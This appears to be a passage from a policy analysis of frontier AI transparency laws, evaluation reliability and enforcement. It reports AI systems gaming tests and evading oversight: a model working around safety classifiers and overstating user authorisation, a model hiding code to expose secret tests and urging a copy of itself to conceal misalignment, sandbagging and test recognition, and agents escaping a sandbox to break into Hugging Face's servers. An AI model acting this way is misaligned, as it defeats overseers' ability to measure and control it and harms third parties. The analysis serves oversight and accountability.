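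Safeguards can change without a new release, as they did for Fable 5 in August. Anthropic's provision refers to a model that a developer "is deploying", so it may not cover changes to a model already in use. The EU Code handles this better by requiring developers to update their Model Report when they have reason to think their justification for release no longer holds, such as when users have found a serious way around the safeguards. Developers must also generally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months.

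### Late cards in 2025

In 2025, when timing was voluntary, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before publishing its model card. It released an experimental version on 25 March, opened it to free users within days, and published a six-page card on 16 April. Google said that the model was still experimental and that a card would follow when it became generally available. Millions of people could already use the model when Google published a fuller technical report, after the card, disclosing that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyber capability.

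In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Those commitments included transparency but set no deadline for a model card, so Google could dispute the charge.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

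Both companies were publishing system cards more promptly by November, when Google released one with Gemini 3 Pro and xAI released one with Grok 4.1. California's governor had signed SB 53 in September, but the law had not yet taken effect, so public criticism may be as good an explanation for the change as the law.

Under SB 53, the Grok 4 card would have been late if the model exceeded the computation threshold. The Gemini case is less certain because Google could have relied on the exception for evaluation, arguing that it released an experimental model in order to evaluate it. That argument looks weak for a model offered to the general public, but a legislature could remove the doubt by stating that an "experimental" or "preview" label makes no difference.

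### Models used only inside the company

A developer normally publishes a system card only when it releases a model externally, although internal use produces some of the most realistic evidence about the model. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The public learned about these cases because Anthropic later released the model.

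California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state exempts them from its public records law. The EU Code requires the Model Report to describe how the developer uses a model in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither California nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or publish.

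The paper, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, proposes a list:

- Capabilities: how the internal model relates to public ones, how it scores on benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- Usage: which tasks it does, whether it works without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
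- Safety measures: what monitoring is in place, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour.

OpenAI's section on the internal deployment of Astra covers part of this list. The company describes encryption of the model's weights, monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, a mandatory alignment test before internal use, and an initial period of restricted access. The section omits how many employees used Astra, how long the model worked unsupervised, and how much computing power it received. Those facts would help a policymaker estimate how much damage an internal failure could do.

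Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Publishing the share of computing devoted to internal research could reveal a developer's strategy and prompt rivals to speed up their own automation. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Charnock and his colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts, and giving the rest to regulators or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They cite a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They concede that summaries can't fully protect a company from embarrassment. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, though, since the embarrassing facts are often the ones a regulator needs.

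Their definition covers models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, evaluation or the maintenance of core infrastructure. It includes public models that also do this work in-house, which a rule limited to unreleased models would miss. However, it leaves out employees' misuse of unreleased models, which SB 53 covers. A legal definition should include both.

One proposal is to report benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The update condition matters more at the current pace of releases. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within a 60-day period, so if reports were due only every 90 days, a regulator could first read about an internal model after its successor had replaced it.

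### What to report about a biological test

None of the laws sets out what a developer must say about an individual test. The most developed proposal for biology is STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and comes with a three-page template. It asks a developer to report on six subjects:

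| Subject | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which ability the test measures, which threat model it informs, what score would be worrying, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are, how experts wrote and checked the answers, and how reliable the graders are |
| Elicitation | Which model version took the test, which safeguards were active, and what tools and attempts it had |
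| Performance | Average scores, the margin of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what results would have changed its mind, and whether staff disagreed |

Most of these items take little effort to report because the testers already know them. The sample question is harder because a realistic one could be dangerous to publish, but a developer can choose a harmless example of the same type.

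The last subject would add the most to the Opus 5.5 summary. Anthropic says certain weaknesses kept the model below CB-2, which implies that a model without them might cross the threshold. If the company listed the weaknesses and said which improvements would change its conclusion, readers could check the next card against that list. STREAM also calls for developers to report how long staff had to consider the results before deployment. If a company released a model two days after its biology tests finished, readers would have good reason to trust the conclusion less, even if every score in the card was correct.

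## How far the reported results can be relied on

A developer can answer every question on the STREAM template honestly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of a model. Scores vary by chance and depend on choices the testers make, and even a precise score may be a poor measure of the harm it is meant to represent. Tests of recent models show how large these errors can be.

### Three successes in ten attempts

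*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in April 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

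It is tempting to call this a 30% success rate, but ten attempts can't establish the rate that precisely. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here *p* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of attempts (10), and *z* is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence:

Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.356

Margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.248

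The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from 22% to 40%. But each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so running 100 would have been expensive.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, double the earlier version's result a month before. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

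A result of zero successes can make a safety claim misleading, because a model that fails all ten attempts at an attack may still be able to carry it out. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts in about one of every 20 such tests, and a developer might then report that it could not carry out the attack.

Counting partial progress gives more information from a few expensive runs. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A system card that gave only the number of full successes would not show how far the other models got.

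### When a score is a lower bound

In AISI's test, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who can use more tokens, and more attempts at the same limit would not have fixed this.

This is one form of weak elicitation. Others include using poor prompts, leaving out useful tools and testing a model that refuses to do the tasks. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability threshold could do any of these without falsifying a result. Readers can partly check for this if the developer reports scores at several budgets. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit than one still rising, although a better prompt or tool might raise it again.

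The same test may also overstate what the model could do in practice. The simulated network had no human defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but AISI can't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability only in that simulation, and the model could do worse against real companies.

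A failed test can also mislead readers. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed the test, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment. If a developer had reported the score without that detail, readers might have been falsely reassured.

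### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". It gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a human would need, not the time the model spends working.

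In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. It hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, for example, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts:

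| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers the tests reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

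Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has its own bias. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model will do the assigned work, but some might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems it avoided. Discarding them would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat most on the tasks it can't do.

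The choice of method could change a safety decision. If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative. A developer that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would be reporting a real result from a respected evaluator, but it would leave out the most important information for readers, which is how much the estimate depends on the method.

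METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This approach is reasonable when a test breaks down, but it provides weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

METR's time-horizon estimates were already highly uncertain for earlier models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end was eight times the lower under the standard method, and nearly 900 times when METR discarded attempts that involved cheating.

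### From a written test to a laboratory

A test of knowledge may be weak evidence of whether someone could use that knowledge to cause harm. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, for example, graded only written plans for acquiring a weapon. Someone who wanted to make one would also need to work with living cells and follow procedures that take days.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers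 who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group:

Risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The ratio is below 1, so the AI group did slightly worse. But only nine people succeeded in total, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with anything from the model cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to more than doubling it.

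The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

Other measures suggest the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

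This is much less help than scores on biology benchmarks might suggest, since leading models outperform experts on several of them. One explanation Hong and colleagues offer is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Another is that participants may not have got as much out of the models as they could have, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

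The trial could understate or overstate the real risk. A determined person might spend longer learning to use the models, and newer models may give better help. But the researchers simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial is still better evidence about novices than a benchmark score, because it measured what people could physically do. But it ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic also raised this problem when it dropped its pledge to pause.

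### Models that recognise a test

The results of all these tests can be relied on only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it can tell that it is being tested.

Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then measure a deception rate of only 1%:

5% × 20% = 1%

Running the test a thousand more times would make the 1% more precise but no more accurate. The same problem could affect tests of dangerous abilities if a model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

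Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in testing, but Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not be sure whether the model was honest or had recognised the tests (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). METR likewise saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

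METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, METR argued, it would probably also detect worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it.

This argument is sensible, but it makes system cards hard to interpret. Readers can't tell from a fall in reported incidents alone whether a model is safer or better at avoiding detection. METR says outsiders can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A card would be more informative if the developer also reported how it looked for misbehaviour and whether it had trained on the model's chain of thought, since that training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

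### Three surveys of what companies publish

Researchers assessing documentation across many companies have mostly measured how much the companies report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on everything from training data to the effects of their products. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed model cards and then used AI to score the documentation of 50 models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks published test results for missing information.

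| Survey | What it covered | How it scored | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies and their flagship models | 100 indicators, checked by researchers | Average 41 out of 100; IBM 95; xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Mamirov and colleagues, model cards | 100 cards on Hugging Face | "Detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" in 11 categories | Over 90% covered model architecture; about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially |
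| Mamirov and colleagues, 50 models | Public documents found by web search | Majority vote of three language models, with extra weight for safety topics | About 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic; below 60% for most providers |
| Reuel and colleagues | About 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks | Automated checks | 96.5% of measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat them |

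The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies did become less open, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. But the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall is an unreliable measure of how much existing companies changed.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their main models but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers can score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

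xAI's results show how much depends on the choice of criteria. It tied for last place in the Transparency Index with 14%, but was among the leaders in the Atlas with about 80%. Both surveys date from December 2025. The Index includes many questions about data, energy use, and customers, whereas safety evaluation and critical risks account for 45% of the Atlas score. The Atlas figure also needs checking because it relies on language models as graders. The paper says that its framework has 23 subsections, but its table lists 36.

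Reuel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether readers can check a score. They looked for test settings, including the wording of the prompt and how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. In cases where a developer and an outsider had reported the same kind of result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and developers none.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Differences in setup could explain many of these gaps without any dishonesty, but readers can't tell when nobody reports the setup. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, including mathematics, so the rates for tests of dangerous abilities could differ.

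### Completeness and rigour

A completeness score can't show whether a test was any good. A checklist might give a developer full marks for stating how many times it ran a test, whether that was 10 or 1,000. A developer that described an easy biology quiz in detail could also score higher than one that ran a careful laboratory trial but kept the methods secret for safety reasons.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its completeness score. In the Transparency Index, companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that didn't. These reports give the public more information, but they don't make the underlying tests more accurate.

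Even so, readers need complete reports to judge rigour. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gives the other two figures and explains the cheating, so readers can see that the 11.3-hour figure is unreliable. If METR had left out this information, the result would have looked more reliable than it was.

Assessing rigour requires examining the test itself. An expert would ask whether the questions represent the threat, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether a different reasonable scoring rule would change the conclusion. That takes far more work than checking for missing fields. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documents for 50 models for less than $3 in total, which explains the appeal of measuring completeness. A regulator could use a similarly cheap check to find missing information, then have its experts examine the few tests that determined whether a model was judged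 safe to release.

### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can examine a test more closely than a reader of the system card, but only if the developer provides enough access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Send prompts and read answers and chains of thought; test versions without refusal training; switch filters off | Fine-tune the model; change how it picks words; see the probability of each output token and how the filters respond | Read and change the model's internal activity; inspect the filters directly |
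| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings and tool configurations | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

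Deeper access can reduce several of the errors described above. Evaluators who see the model's output probabilities can estimate some success rates from fewer attempts. If they can fine-tune the model, they are less likely to miss an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. If they can examine its internal activity, they might find signs that it recognises a test or is deliberately underperforming. Showing how well a written biology test predicts performance in laboratory work would still require a different experiment.

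In practice, evaluators often get less than level 1. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had longer with Opus 5.5, but its 10 business days were still half the Code's figure. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they have little time to design new tests or repeat those that fail.

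Access to the models themselves is better. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which together come close to level 1 access. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers level 2 details of their safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had evaluated a closed model with full internal access by January 2026.

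Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can see output probabilities might be able to work out a model's size, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and the model may change during a long evaluation. The paper argues that developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, restricting accounts and using confidentiality agreements, and that level 2 access is already feasible. That seems right for the largest companies, which have given outsiders many parts of this access before. But the levels are the paper's own interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, and the AI Office may interpret the word differently.

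### Have outsiders confirmed what developers say?

Outside tests have supported some important claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, which supports part of Anthropic's claim, but AISI's April test doesn't show that the model was uniquely dangerous or could defeat well-defended networks.

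METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but its agreement is harder to count as independent because some of the evidence came from OpenAI. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. An evaluator can learn from such a statement that it has missed something, but it can't confirm the company's results without seeing them.

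None of these evaluations overturned a developer's central claim about a dangerous ability. Outsiders have had a clearer effect on safeguards, where a successful attack is hard to dispute, as in the METR employee's test of Anthropic's internal systems. Proving that a developer has underestimated what a model can do is much harder, especially in a week.

The lack of public contradiction from evaluators is also weak evidence that developers are right, because developers can control what evaluators publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private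 information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers could reduce this problem without waiting for compulsory audits by writing METR's informal understanding into their contracts with evaluators. The developer could then remove trade secrets and dangerous details but could not block the evaluator's conclusion. If a removal might change how readers see the risk, the evaluator could say so.

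## How false statements and broken commitments are found and punished

Outside evaluators can test a model but rarely see whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. The state laws prohibit developers from lying about this and give employees, officials and, in Illinois, auditors some chance of noticing a breach.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Illinois will have a similar ban from January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

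California also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A company that skips a test it promised in the framework violates this requirement. If it then writes in its system card that it ran the test, it also makes a false statement. If its managers reasonably believed that staff had run the test, the law's good-faith exception would excuse the false statement but not the failure to run the test.

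Evidence that a developer made a false statement or broke a commitment is usually inside the company, in test logs, emails and minutes of safety meetings. The ban on false statements therefore does little unless someone brings that evidence out.

### What employees can report

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The term refers to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It probably covers a scientist who runs the biology tests, but probably not a salesperson who learned that the tests never happened or a contractor at an outside testing company.

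Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Now that large developers must comply with their frameworks, an employee who reports a broken commitment is more likely to be protected.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer and ask for an injunction. This is the only part of SB 53 that private individuals can enforce. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year.

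Employees can reveal a breach that no outsider would know to look for. However, if only eight people worked on a test, the company may easily guess which of them reported it. *SB 53* exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law. This helps protect the employee, but it also means the public may never hear about the problem.

### What developers must tell the state

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement agency, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. The law lists four kinds of incident:

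- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

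The first three require actual harm to someone or something. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it applies only if the developer detects the deception and judges it serious enough.

The Office also receives large developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and must limit access to staff who need to know the contents. These officials could notice a contradiction, such as a company writing in April that it monitored its internal agents closely and reporting in July that some had gone unmonitored for weeks. But they see only what the developer chose to summarise. The summaries may be more useful later, because they record what the company claimed on a given date, before anyone knew the outcome.

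### What an auditor could catch

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of whether large developers comply with their frameworks. From 2028, developers will publish redacted summaries and give the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

An audit works best on promises that leave a record. If a framework requires two people to approve every transfer of model weights, an auditor can pick 50 transfers at random and look for both approvals. If the approvals were missing from 10% of all transfers, the chance that the sample would contain no violation is:

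0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If they were missing from only 1%, the chance would be:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The auditor would almost certainly notice if a developer routinely ignored the rule but would probably miss an occasional lapse, and a single unauthorised transfer could be enough for a theft. An auditor would also struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" security, because almost any measures would satisfy it.

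Annual audits are slow compared with the pace of releases. A developer could breach its framework in February and replace the model by April, months before the auditor arrived. Auditors may also be lenient if developers choose and pay them, as companies generally do in financial auditing, because a strict auditor could lose the client.

California considered audits before Illinois did. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, with a delay to let an auditing industry grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. AB 1405, a separate California bill introduced in 2025, provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A registry could help developers find auditors and help the state notice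 bad ones, but it doesn't require any developer to be audited.

### How much a violation costs

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
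| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The law firm O'Melveny points out that California's penalties apply only to large developers. For the smallest of these, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum of $1 million for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. A company earning at that rate takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum penalty in the EU would be about $600 million.

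A fine deters a company financially only if the expected cost of the violation exceeds the gain:

Chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If delaying a release by a week to finish the promised safeguards cost only 1% of that, the company would save nearly $4 million by breaking its promise. A single maximum fine of $1 million would be less than that gain even if the company were certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of a penalty, the expected fine would be $100,000.

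This calculation leaves out bad publicity, which may cost a company much more than the fine. It also treats the breach as a single violation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or as one for each day or each model. If a court counted each day separately, a three-month breach could cost up to $90 million.

The state also needs people who can recognise a violation, because a larger maximum fine would achieve little if nobody in the attorney general's office could interpret a test log. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain report that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

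### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

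The safeguards in question concern misalignment. They should prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The two sides disagree about when the framework requires them:

- Midas Project: when a model has High cyber capability.
- OpenAI: when a model has High cyber capability *and* long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

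Both sides accept that the model had High cyber capability. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI broke its framework regardless of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI complied only if its own reading is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

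To assess GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt a confident finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy OpenAI's framework refers to, though it doesn't prove that the model had it. When a company can't measure the ability that triggers a safeguard, the cautious choice is to apply the safeguard.

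If OpenAI's explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI may have owed the public a revised text with a justification. Explaining what the framework already meant would require no revision, so a developer has an interest in calling any such statement a clarification.

The ban on false statements would be harder to enforce here than the duty to comply. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Even if a court rejected its reading of the framework, the company could argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

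Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling or penalty had followed by the end of November 2026. The lack of a ruling or penalty doesn't mean the state accepted OpenAI's argument, because the attorney general may have found no violation, decided the case was too difficult, or never opened an investigation. If his office published a short explanation when it closed a case, other developers would at least know how it interprets the law.

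Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". A developer chooses its own plan and can change it, so following it is a modest requirement. But the dispute shows that a company can benefit from ambiguity in its plan. California could remove that benefit by requiring courts to interpret ambiguous commitments against the developer, as they often interpret ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them. Developers would then have a reason to clarify their commitments before a release.

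### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers, reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

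SB 53 did not lead to either disclosure. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the California, New York and Illinois laws would require a report. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

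The list of critical safety incidents helps to explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but no resulting deaths or injuries are known. The agents attacked another company's servers, but the known damage was far below California's definition of a catastrophe. The best remaining argument for a report is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but the state would have to show that this revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

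A regulator should clearly be told when a developer loses control of its agents and they attack another company, whether or not the law requires it. LawAI argues that incident reports matter because companies know much more about AI risks than governments do, and because real events can help settle disagreements that arguments can't. A law that requires reports only after deaths or injuries will miss many of the events that governments could learn from before anyone is hurt.

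Federal rules didn't close the gap. In early August, the White House showed companies a version of its plan for overseeing powerful models that had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after the bill became law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. That requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that took over the developer's own systems or broke into an outside system without reaching confidential data.

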